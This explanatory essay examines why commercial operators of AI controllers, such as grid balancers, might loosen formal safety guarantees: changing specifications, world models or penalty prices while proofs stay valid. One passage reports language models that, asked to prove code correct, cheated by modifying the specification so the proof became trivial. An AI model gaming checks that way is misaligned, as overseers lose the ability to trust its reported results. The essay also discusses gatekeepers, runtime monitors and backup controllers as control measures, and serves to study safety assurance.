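# Economic pressure to loosen formal safety guarantees on AI-run systems

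## What does a formal guarantee on an AI controller promise, and why might it not last?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematically checked claim that a system will stay within set limits, or will break them with at most a stated probability, given a mathematical description of its surroundings. Engineers already produce such guarantees for some robots, aircraft controllers and medical-device software. Some AI researchers want to extend them to far more capable AI, so that it could run power grids, factories or transport without a person approving every step. They expect the use of guarantees to spread because these systems would be commercially valuable. But the same value could later give an organisation that earns money from running such a system a reason to weaken its guarantee.

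*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest definition of a formal guarantee. It is a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The guarantee they define combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. An AI that balances flows on an electricity grid can illustrate all three.

### The parts of a guarantee

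Grid operators work under hard limits even without AI. Supply must equal demand, flows must stay within thermal and voltage limits, and the system must stay stable through credible failures (*Assured autonomy*, 2025). The thermal limit exists because a line that carries too much current overheats and sags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takes over the balancing and decides every five minutes how much each power station should generate and which batteries should charge. One of the lines it relies on is rated at 1,000 megawatts.

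The world model is a mathematical description of this grid and anything around it that matters for safety, including the lines, the weather, the demand and the ways equipment fails. It predicts what would follow from any instruction the AI might give. Physics describes the lines well, but customers are harder to model because nobody has an accurate theory of when people will plug in their cars. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that lists a set of possible behaviours without ranking them by likelihood, so the verifier has to check the specification against every one.

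The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. Here it might require that the probability of any line exceeding its rating over the next hour stay at or below 1 in 100,000, even if one other line or power station suddenly fails. Somebody chose both tolerances in that requirement, the 1,000-megawatt rating and the 1 in 100,000 limit.

The verifier checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model. It relies on a certificate, a piece of evidence that is hard to find but much easier to check. One kind, the barrier certificate, gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any state that breaks a limit. If the score never rises on average from one step to the next while the AI is in charge, the chance of ever breaking a limit is no greater than the starting score. A starting score of 0.00001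 therefore proves the 1-in-100,000 bound. A powerful, untrusted AI can search for the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that, for formal proofs, the checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and can read.

Ordinary testing gives much less assurance than a formal guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and they want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. Most AI work on grids currently relies on simulations and solvers instead. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes language-model agents that try each action in a simulated copy of the network, use a standard power-flow solver to look for violations, and roll the copy back if a plan has made matters worse. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, recommends a similar design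 in which trusted solvers do the numerical work and enforce the limits, while the language model only plans and translates. These checks are useful, but they test only the conditions that someone has simulated and put no proven bound on what happens across all the conditions the grid might meet.

### What the definition requires

Definition 3.1 of the position paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed-safe system. The specification must express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and err on the side of caution where feasible.

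An appendix formally defines a specification as a function that takes a controller and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the grid example, that number could be the probability of staying within limits for the next hour. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if it falls in "some permissible set", in this case 0.99999 to 1.

The formal definition doesn't specify who chooses the permissible set. Only the prose definition calls for collective deliberation, and only "ideally". An operator could lower the bottom of the set from 0.99999 to 0.999 on its own authority, accepting a hundred times the risk, and still have a valid certificate and a system that is guaranteed safe in the formal sense.

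The guarantee also depends on the world model being right, so someone has to keep the model accurate for as long as the controller runs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A specification proved over n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 90 per cent, which leaves up to a 10 per cent chance that the model will be wrong at some point in the year and the proof will no longer apply.

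### The gatekeeper and the backup

A safety proof restrains an AI only if it is enforced. A gatekeeper enforces it by blocking any action that doesn't pass the verifier. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, made the gatekeeper the centre of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. He proposed to build it with the help of frontier AI, which would draft the world model and specification for human experts to audit, search for the proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify.

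Such a system runs with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The main controller is the high-performing AI. The monitor checks incoming measurements against the world model for signs of a mismatch, such as a power line running hotter than the model predicts for its load. If a check fails, the backup takes over. The backup is simpler and more cautious, and its guarantee holds in a wider range of situations, but it performs less well. On the grid, it might keep every line well below its rating and use expensive local power stations to make up the difference.

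The backup is there because switching off is often unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving self-driving car, and the same is true of a power grid, which has to balance supply and demand at every moment. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists one existing design with such a backup, Black-Box Simplex, which can switch to a verified safety controller without access to the main controller's inner workings. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe the option of deploying the AI for a fixed period, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the AI passes verification again.

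Someone has to be responsible for these safeguards and decide how large a mismatch should trigger the monitor, how long the backup stays in control, and whether the expiry date can be pushed back by a week.

### The commercial strategy, and what became of it

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gave commerce a central role in getting the gatekeeper adopted. He argued that however safe a system is, it achieves little unless people will accept it in place of less safe alternatives. The programme would therefore start by showing, in at least one narrow domain, that a verified AI could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Full deployment in that domain would have to be worth billions of pounds, and balancing electricity grids was first on his list of candidates. Success would persuade scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees was practical and economically viable. That would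 in turn help the main players agree to use powerful AI only inside such systems, a claim Dalrymple supported with a simplified game-theoretic model.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a call for proposals from August 2024, funded the commercial half of the plan. It aimed to rebut the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI. The first phase offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to study customers' needs and draft models and specifications by hand. Two to four teams would then build a proof of concept and a deployable product. The stretch goal was for an operator to put a safeguarded AI to practical use by 2028, and the suggested uses included real-time power dispatch.

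ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop would probably arrive without its help. ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications for its main phase closed, and widened the remaining work from controlling physical systems to building a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

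In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out its new course in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. She moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tooling. She also judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. The thesis still gives grid balancing as an example of a domain where organisations could responsibly adopt autonomous control, with benefits in the hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

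The plan still includes commerce, but gives less prominence to the agreement that commerce was supposed to lead to. Ammann expects that commercialisation may drive adoption and attract investment. She leaves open how verified products can reach real operations, commercially or otherwise, "without weakening the assurance and trust story that makes them valuable". The change in the plan makes that question harder. Under a general rule that powerful AI runs only behind a gatekeeper, an operator who quietly relaxed the check would be breaking that rule. Without such a rule, restraint has to come from the operator's own contract, regulator and conscience, and its competitors may be running AI with no formal guarantee.

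### The worry

A formal guarantee proves that a given controller meets a given specification in a given world model. It holds in practice only while the operator keeps using that specification and model and sends every action through the verifier, and the proof cannot make the operator do so. A commercially successful AI controller may give its operator a steady reason to change one of these things, and the operator can often do so without invalidating any certificate.

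"Loosening" here means any change that lets the AI do more than the original guarantee allowed. On the grid, the operator might raise the line's rating in the specification from 1,000 to 1,100 megawatts, or the accepted risk to 1 in 10,000. It might change the world model to exclude the possibility that one storm brings down two lines. It might also let instructions marked urgent bypass the verifier and go straight to the power stations.

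Some loosening is sensible. A transmission line can carry more power on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, so an operator who adds reliable weather measurements to the model has a good reason to raise the limit to match. The worry is that an operator will loosen the guarantee because doing so is profitable, on evidence that would not have been good enough when the guarantee was first written.

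Loosening a guarantee also differs from getting it wrong at the start. The grid is in the same danger whether an engineer typed in 1,100 megawatts by mistake on the first day or a manager raised the figure three years later, but the two problems need different remedies. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the first problem at length. A specification may rest on a measurable proxy for harm that stops tracking real harm once a capable AI optimises against it, and a world model may leave out an effect that turns out to matter. Better modelling and closer auditing before deployment address both errors, but do little about a sound specification that its owner later rewrites. That risk depends on who has the authority to make the change and who else can see it.

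Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that safety measures create an incentive to cut corners. They reply that testing every new AI system from scratch is expensive, whereas a good specification and a good verification method can serve many systems, which lowers the cost per system and so reduces the temptation. This is a fair answer about the cost of checking, but it doesn't address the income an operator loses whenever the verifier rejects a profitable action. They also point out that outsiders and regulators can read and challenge an explicit specification, which is hard to do with an opaque AI. This argument is stronger, but it depends on the operator publishing the specification and its amendments, and on somebody reading them.

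No formally guaranteed AI controller appears to have spent years in commercial service, so how operators would behave is still unknown. As of December 2026, the work on grids is at an earlier stage. One Oxford project linked to ARIA's programme, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, aims to produce test problems, a software platform for training and benchmarking, and a list of what a gatekeeper would need. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. ARIA's own open call, listed on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, is for security-critical software.

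Ammann's closest example of a field test is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Those components were conventional software, and the testers were hired to attack them. Nobody has yet run a corresponding test in which the system's owner would earn more if its limits were loosened. The case for expecting owners to loosen limits therefore has to rest on economic theory, the history of other industries that wrote or checked their own safety limits, and AI systems already in use under weaker kinds of assurance.

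## Why would success create pressure to loosen the guarantee?

Economists use a shadow price to measure what a limit costs whoever has to obey it. Let V(L) be the most an operator can earn from its system while respecting a safety limit L. The shadow price of the limit is the derivative dV/dL, roughly the extra amount the operator would earn if L increased by one unit.

A limit costs money only when it blocks something profitable. When a 1,000-megawatt line carries 600 megawatts on a mild night, a higher rating would earn its operator nothing, so the limit's shadow price is zero. The shadow price becomes positive on a windy evening, when the line is full and more cheap power from one end could replace expensive gas generation in a city at the other. A commercially successful AI is good at finding profitable things to do, so it is likely to reach its limits more often than the cautious human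 dispatchers it replaced.

Grid operators already calculate these prices. PJM, which manages a large multi-state grid in the US, applies the term to transmission limits in its *Executive Summary for Package A* (2018). PJM also sets a "penalty factor", which the US energy regulator, FERC (2019), describes as the most the system will pay to rearrange generation before it lets flows exceed a limit. The default in the day-ahead market is $30,000 per megawatt-hour, according to PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*. In January 2026, PJM (2026) posted a notice setting it at $2,000 for a list of named lines and other equipment, because those limits made it hard to reach valid market solutions. That reason is practical rather than commercial, but PJM already puts a price on its line limits and can change that price by posting a notice.

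A high shadow price can also be useful. *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC* (2023), Justia's summary of a US court case, explains that the penalty factor is supposed to attract investment that would relieve the bottleneck. But a second transmission line takes years to build, while an operator can edit a tolerance in an afternoon.

### What loosening one line is worth

*Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) describes a way to run a power grid at the lowest average generation cost while keeping the probability that any line exceeds its rating below a chosen value. In a model of the Pacific Northwest grid with 9 per cent wind power, standard dispatch, which ignores the uncertainty in the wind, left eight lines at risk, two of them with a 50 per cent chance of overload. Capping the chance of overload at 1 per cent removed the problem.

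An example with invented figures shows what such a cap costs. A line is rated at 1,000 megawatts, and the AI plans its flow for each hour. The actual flow differs from the plan by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 40 megawatts. A normal distribution is reasonable when many small errors add up. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) found line flows close to normal even where the individual power sources were not. Under a cap p, the highest flow the AI may plan is 1,000 − 40z megawatts, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability p. The line is congested for 3,000 hours a year, and each megawatt-hour it carries in those hours earns the operator £20.

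| Cap on the chance of overload | Highest planned flow, 40 MW error | Highest planned flow, 20 MW error | Expected overload hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 876 MW | 938 MW | 3 |
| 1% | 907 MW | 953 MW | 30 |
| 5% | 934 MW | 967 MW | 150 |

With the 40-megawatt error, loosening the cap from 0.1 to 5 per cent lets the AI plan for another 58 megawatts. Each extra megawatt is worth £60,000 a year, so the operator earns about £3.5 million more. Expected overload hours rise from 3 to 150.

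The first loosening earns the most per extra overload hour. Moving the cap from 0.1 to 1 per cent earns about £1.8 million for 27 more overload hours, or £68,000 for each, while moving it from 1 to 5 per cent earns £1.6 million for 120 more, or £14,000 for each. The shadow price falls from about £238,000 per expected overload hour at the 0.1 per cent cap to £7,800 at 5 per cent. The operator of a very strict guarantee therefore has the most to gain from a small relaxation, which is also the kind that looks most harmless.

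The world model's assumption that errors follow a normal distribution is worth £18 million a year, about five times as much as raising the cap from 0.1 to 5 per cent. If the operator knew only the average and standard deviation of the error, a standard worst-case bound would limit the planned flow at the 1 per cent cap to 602 megawatts instead of 907.

Suppose the AI gets better at forecasting and the error halves to 20 megawatts. The strict cap then permits 938 megawatts, more than the loosest cap allowed before. (Updating the world model this way is also a loosening, but a justified one if the forecasts are that good.) Weakening the cap to 5 per cent would add only 29 megawatts, worth £1.7 million, which is half the previous reward.

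The reward for loosening the guarantee is proportional to the size of the error, the value of a megawatt-hour and the number of congested hours. AI therefore lowers the pressure when it reduces uncertainty and raises it when it makes capacity more valuable, for instance by finding buyers for wind power that used to go to waste. If a controller halved the error and doubled the value of a megawatt-hour, the reward would stay the same.

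### Whose losses count

So far the example has counted only income. Bienstock and colleagues explain that a line above its rating becomes more likely to trip out of service, and that if several key lines trip, the failure can cascade across the grid. Suppose that one overload hour in 5,000 sets off a blackout costing £200 million. Each overload hour then costs society £40,000 on average, and the 147 extra hours under the 5 per cent cap cost £5.9 million a year, which is more than the £3.5 million they earn.

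The operator may see it differently, because homes and businesses that lose power bear most of the damage. If the operator pays a fifth of the cost, its expected loss is £1.2 million and it comes out £2.3 million ahead. Left to itself, it would keep loosening the cap to about 4.8 per cent, where the shadow price falls to the £8,000 it expects to pay per overload hour. If the whole cost were counted, the loosening would stop at about 0.7 per cent. On these figures the original 0.1 per cent cap was too strict, so some loosening would be right, but the operator wants far more than would be best for society.

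If the AI's error is halved, the operator's preferred cap falls from 4.8 to about 2 per cent. If the value of a megawatt-hour doubles instead, the cap rises to 12 per cent.

The rarity of blackouts makes the problem worse. At the 5 per cent cap, this line causes a blackout about once in 33 years. A manager who loosened the cap and stayed for a decade would have roughly a three-in-four chance of leaving with £35 million in extra income and no blackout. Bonuses and promotions depend on that income. An owner who cares much less about losses twenty years from now than about this year's profit would make the same choice even if they understood the odds.

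Rivals can add to this pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three sources of the pressure on AI laboratories to race: discounting of the future, harm to others, and the contest itself. An operator faces the first two even as a monopoly. The contest matters more to a haulage firm or a factory, which a competitor with looser limits can undercut.

Most research on such contests concerns developing AI rather than using it to run things, so it is only indirect evidence about operators. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closely relevant to the effect of success. It models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence and finds a critical market size. Below that size, achieving the technology has a positive expected payoff for the firms. Above it, they race even though the expected payoff is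 negative. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states competing over dangerous military technology and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly changes the chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but built up risk, and the study traced unsafe choices to falling behind.

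Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy prematurely, but that firms may instead hold back and let a rival do the risky experimenting. An operator unsure whether a 5 per cent cap is survivable might wait for another operator to try it first.

### Why an honest promise may not hold

An operator can sincerely intend to keep a strict cap and later stop wanting to, without learning anything new about the risk. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic account, illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built there, but once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build unless the law forbids it, and the government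 then pays for the dams.

In the first of two periods, people make decisions that depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. Once those decisions have been made, the policymaker chooses whatever is best from then on, without accounting for how the expectation of that choice affected them. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly at every step may end up with a worse result than a binding rule would have given.

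A strict guarantee helps an operator get its AI approved by reassuring the regulator, the people who live near the equipment and the customers who will depend on it. Once the approvals are granted and the money is spent, the operator no longer needs the guarantee for that purpose, but still bears its cost in every congested hour. So although the operator's best plan on the first day was to promise 0.1 per cent and keep to it, by the third year it may do better to ask for 5 per cent.

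A closer parallel to the flood plain would be a company that builds a data centre at the far end of the congested line, knowing that 876 megawatts can't supply both it and the city. The company would have built somewhere else if it had believed the cap would hold, but it expects that nobody will leave a finished data centre without power. Once the data centre is running, raising the cap may be the least bad option, and an official who agrees to it will have a good case.

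The number can still change. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, provided it sets them out beforehand. A specification could, for example, tie the line's rating to measured wind and temperature from the start. The theory also applies less strongly in some cases. An operator that needs approval for its next ten lines has a reason to keep its word on the first one, as long as the people who grant approval find out what it did.

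### Spending safety on performance

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to use a safer system more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving worse. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* describes the evidence for this effect as especially strong in NASCAR racing. Many other studies, including some that followed up Peltzman's, found little or no effect. Trammell thinks compensation is usually partial, since measured safety improvements mostly do reduce harm, but he warns that it can be slow to appear because drivers need time to learn that their cars have become safer.

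Trammell uses a small model to show when the effect should be large. A firm chooses how capable an AI to deploy, C, given the amount of safety work others have already done, S. It avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S). Its payoff is C + k if it avoids catastrophe and zero if it doesn't, where k is the value of life without the AI. The firm's best choice is C = S − k, provided S is larger than k. When k is zero, doubling the safety work leads the firm to double the capability, so the chance of survival stays at about 37 per cent however much safety work is done. When k is positive, which he considers the more typical case, more safety work lowers the chance of survival from certainty towards 37 per cent, because the firm now finds it worthwhile to deploy AI that it would otherwise have avoided.

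That result depends on capability having no upper limit. Aircraft had to become fairly safe before many people would fly, so early improvements probably led to more crashes. Later ones made each flight much safer, because there is little to gain from flying an airliner recklessly. A racing driver, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster. Compensation should be strongest where safety concerns hold people back most. One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI developers were holding back that much. If they aren't, safety improvements would lead to little extra risk-taking.

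A binding formal guarantee creates this sort of restraint. When the forecasting error on the invented line halved, the AI could have kept planning for 876 megawatts, and the chance of an overload would have dropped below one in a billion. Under a fixed 0.1 per cent cap it planned for 938 instead, so overloads stayed at three hours a year and the whole improvement went into income. But the cap also stopped the operator from earning still more by accepting more overloads than before, which is the danger described in Trammell's model. To do that, the operator would have to change the written cap, whereas a driver can just speed up.

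Competition strengthens the effect. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out a safety-performance trade-off model in a 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how it works. In the model, a firm can reach only a certain level of performance at each level of safety. A firm that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, which improves its chances against rivals as long as it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. Firms respond by moving to higher performance, and competition can push them until the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

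As in Trammell's model, a ceiling on performance changes the result. If firms are already so close to the highest performance they can afford that going further would be prohibitively expensive, they can't trade the extra safety for more performance, and risk falls. Small safety improvements therefore help most where firms are careless, because careless firms are already at the ceiling, while more careful firms have room to speed up. The model can even produce higher total risk after a breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice because two restrictive assumptions would both have to hold. The announcement also lists the absence of regulation among the factors that make risk compensation more likely. For a guaranteed controller, this suggests that cheaper proofs and better models will make operation safer only if somebody other than the operator keeps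 the tolerance fixed.

### The value a guarantee gives up

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, which set out the strategy behind ARIA's original programme, includes an appendix with a game model that quantifies the economic returns lost to guarantees. Two players each choose between mainstream AI and AI that runs only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1. Guarantees make an accident less likely, but for T years, until the most dangerous period is over, they reduce the AI's economic returns to a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn.

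Dalrymple argues that the players could agree to the guaranteed path if it took less than 15 years of research and yielded more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. The agreement would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by breaking it alone. He estimated that people then expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent.

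The appendix works through a more favourable case, in which the restriction lasts 10 years and the players earn 16.9 per cent of normal returns until it ends. Over the long run they keep about 66 per cent of the total value. At Dalrymple's discount rate of 5.33 per cent, about 59 per cent of the total value arrives after the tenth year, and the other 7 percentage points come from the reduced returns before then. The same calculation for 15 years and 5 per cent gives just under half.

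These totals do not include the value the players give up each year the restriction lasts, which is 95 per cent of what is available at the 5 per cent threshold and 83 per cent in the favourable case. This forgone value is the shadow price added up over the whole range from guaranteed to unconstrained operation, so it is the most an operator could gain by abandoning the guarantee. It can grow even as the guarantee becomes more competitive. If unconstrained AI became ten times as valuable and the guaranteed share rose from 5 to 17 per cent, the forgone value would be almost nine times as large.

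In the model, players hold back because they fear an accident that would wipe out everything for both of them. As the assumed chance of such an accident with mainstream AI rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, to a stag hunt, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows it. At still higher risk, their interests no longer conflict. An operator deciding whether to loosen a 5 per cent cap on one power line has no such fear, and others would bear most of the loss from an accident. The model therefore gives little reason to expect restraint from individual operators, even if its argument about major powers is correct.

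But the 5 per cent threshold is for an agreement about superhuman AI in general, and a well-chosen application could do far better. On the invented line, income under the strict cap is only about 6 per cent lower than under the loose one. A guarantee that cost so little would be much easier to leave in place.

### What holds an operator back

Operators lose money when equipment fails, which reduces their profit from loosening the guarantee. Suppose that one overload hour in 50 trips the line and disables it for 24 congested hours. Each trip costs the operator about £450,000 in lost income, and the 147 extra overload hours cause roughly three trips a year, costing £1.3 million. This loss and the operator's fifth of the blackout costs cut the profit from loosening from £3.5 million to about £1 million. If the law made the operator pay for more of the blackout, the profit would soon disappear.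 Insurance could have a similar effect if the premium rose with the cap.

Customers may pay for the guarantee itself. Dalrymple chose candidate applications partly because a lack of reliability was keeping AI out of them, so buyers there might choose a guaranteed system over a faster system without a guarantee. On the hypothetical power line, the extra £3.5 million from relaxing the cap is 6.6 per cent of what the operator earns in congested hours under the strict cap. If customers paid a 7 per cent premium for power delivered under the strict cap, and stopped paying that premium when the operator relaxed it, the operator would earn less by relaxing it.

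Competition does not necessarily erode safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which analyses the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, accepts that competitive pressure can lead reasonable actors to a less safe result. It adds that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome, and that the effects have to be established in each setting. Nobody has measured these effects for a controller with a formal safety guarantee.

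A tripped line costs the operator money whether or not anyone else knows why it tripped, but reputation and the assurance premium discourage loosening the cap only if customers can tell that it has changed. An operator that raises its cap from 0.1 to 5 per cent without telling customers can collect both the premium and the extra £3.5 million as long as nothing fails.

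## How can a guarantee lose force while its proof stays valid?

A proof that a controller meets a strict specification also proves that it meets every weaker one, so the verifier will report no error when an operator relaxes a limit.

Let B be the set of outcomes the controller might produce in the world model, and S the set of outcomes the specification accepts. The proof shows that B lies inside S. If the operator replaces S with a larger set S′, B also lies inside S′, so the old certificate remains valid. The system does not become more dangerous until the operator installs a more profitable controller whose behaviour fits inside S′ but not S. The new controller's certificate is as sound as the old one.

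A proof also stays valid when an operator adds assumptions, but the guarantee then covers fewer situations. A proof that a grid stays within its limits in all weather also covers mild weather, so an operator can remove storms from the world model without invalidating the proof. The operator can then certify a new controller that is safe only when there are no storms. Programmers who verify software call adding assumptions "strengthening the precondition" and guaranteeing less "weakening the postcondition".

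### Changing the specification

The simplest change is a wider tolerance, such as raising the cap on the invented power line from 0.1 to 5 per cent. An auditor who compared both versions of the specification would see that one number had changed and could ask for the evidence behind it. But the current certificate doesn't record the earlier cap, so an auditor who had only that certificate would find nothing wrong.

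An operator can also drop a clause. If the grid specification no longer required the limit to hold after the sudden failure of another line or power station, the AI could sell the capacity it had been holding in reserve. Adding an exception can have the same effect. If the limit lapses "during a declared emergency", its strength depends on how often the operator declares one. An auditor could read the exception in the specification, but would need the operating log to learn how many hours it had applied last year.

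Even experts can overlook a missing clause in a specification. IronFleet is a distributed computer system that its developers verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts how other researchers found that IronFleet's specification never required it to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. When they disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, Dafny still verified the faulty program. On a grid, a similar gap could let a power station act twice on one instruction to raise its output by 50 megawatts.

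AI systems have weakened specifications too. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that when language models had to prove code correct, their most common way of cheating was to modify the specification. In one example, a model deleted the keyword that introduces a program's promises, which turned all the promises into assumptions and made the proof trivial. The researchers caught such edits by comparing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each function's specification before and after the model worked on it. An auditor could do the same for a grid controller. A different hash would show that the specification had changed, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the change was justified.

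### Turning a limit into a price

An operator can keep a limit in the specification but attach a price to breaking it. PJM, the US grid manager discussed earlier, does this openly through the penalty factors in its market software. That software has no formal guarantee, but it shows how an operator can weaken a limit without removing it.

With a hard limit, the software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand while keeping the flow f on a line at or below its limit L. With a priced limit, it minimises the cost of generation plus λ × max(0, f − L), where λ is the penalty factor, so the flow can exceed L when reducing it would cost more than λ. If avoiding one megawatt-hour of excess flow would cost $2,500, the software would avoid it at PJM's default penalty of $30,000 but allow it at the $2,000 penalty that PJM set for some equipment. L is the same in both cases, and a proof that the software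 always finds the cheapest solution would be valid in both.

A priced limit works like a hard one only while its shadow price stays below the penalty for exceeding it, so it can stop holding without anyone editing it. If an AI keeps finding more valuable uses for a power line, the shadow price of the line's limit may eventually rise above a penalty that once looked prohibitive. An auditor who checked only the line's rating would miss this, but the market results would show how often the software exceeded the limit and incurred the penalty.

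### Changing the world model

On the hypothetical power line, assuming normally distributed errors added far more capacity than loosening the cap. An operator who wants more capacity might therefore gain more by revising the world model, as one bank revised the model that measured its trading risk. The auditor would still see an unchanged specification and a valid proof. To find the problem, the auditor would have to compare the model's predictions with measurements from the real grid.

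A rule for self-driving cars shows how much the assumptions can matter. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, designed the rules so that they could prove that a car obeying them would never cause an accident. One rule sets the minimum distance a car must keep from the car in front:

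d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

The formula adds the distance the rear car travels while reacting to its braking distance, then subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here *vᵣ* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* while it reacts, then brakes at *b* or more, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The formula covers the worst case under these assumptions, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up.

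Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The table compares two sets of assumptions about the rear car. The last row assumes that cars are 5 metres long and all keep the minimum gap.

| | Cautious assumptions | Permissive assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, ρ | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration while reacting, a | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
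| Rear car's braking, b | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Distance travelled while reacting | 21.5 m | 10.3 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 66.1 m | 36.8 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 62.6 m | 22.0 m |
| Cars per lane per hour | 1,065 | 2,667 |

The permissive assumptions let the lane carry two and a half times as many cars. Both columns use the same theorem and the same specification, that the rear car must not hit the front one. The version of the theorem proved in Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) requires only that the braking values satisfy 0 < b < B, and the values in both columns do. Hasuo notes that the values depend on factors such as traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicle's specifications. He also quotes an example set of values from the literature, which would give a gap of 34 metres at this speed.

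The permissive column may be reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a robotic car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively. But suppose a car keeps the 22-metre gap and its worn brakes can slow it at only 4 m/s² instead of 6. If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the rear car will hit it at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h. The theorem would still be true, because it applies only to a car that can brake at 6 m/s².

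Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who invented RSS, argued that regulation should set these numbers to reasonable values, because a high value of B makes the model more reliable but forces cars to drive very defensively. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary.

### Calibrating the rule for traffic

Several groups have since looked for ways to make RSS less restrictive. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined it in a joint project with Intel, which was running RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, they calculated minimum gaps of 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car could brake. A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave too large a gap to be useful on a summer day. They wanted the system to be as permissive as possible without breaking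 its safety constraints, and warned that very conservative values could make a car "quite annoying on the road". Similar concerns have since led at least one company to tune its vehicles to drive more assertively.

To solve this, Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing driving conditions into many small segments, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety separately in each. The car would keep a short gap on dry road and a much longer one where it might meet ice. They did not want to feed probability distributions into the formula, because that could give up much of the benefit of having a proof. They also rejected using "worst" cases that are only probably the worst, which they said would hide the problem.

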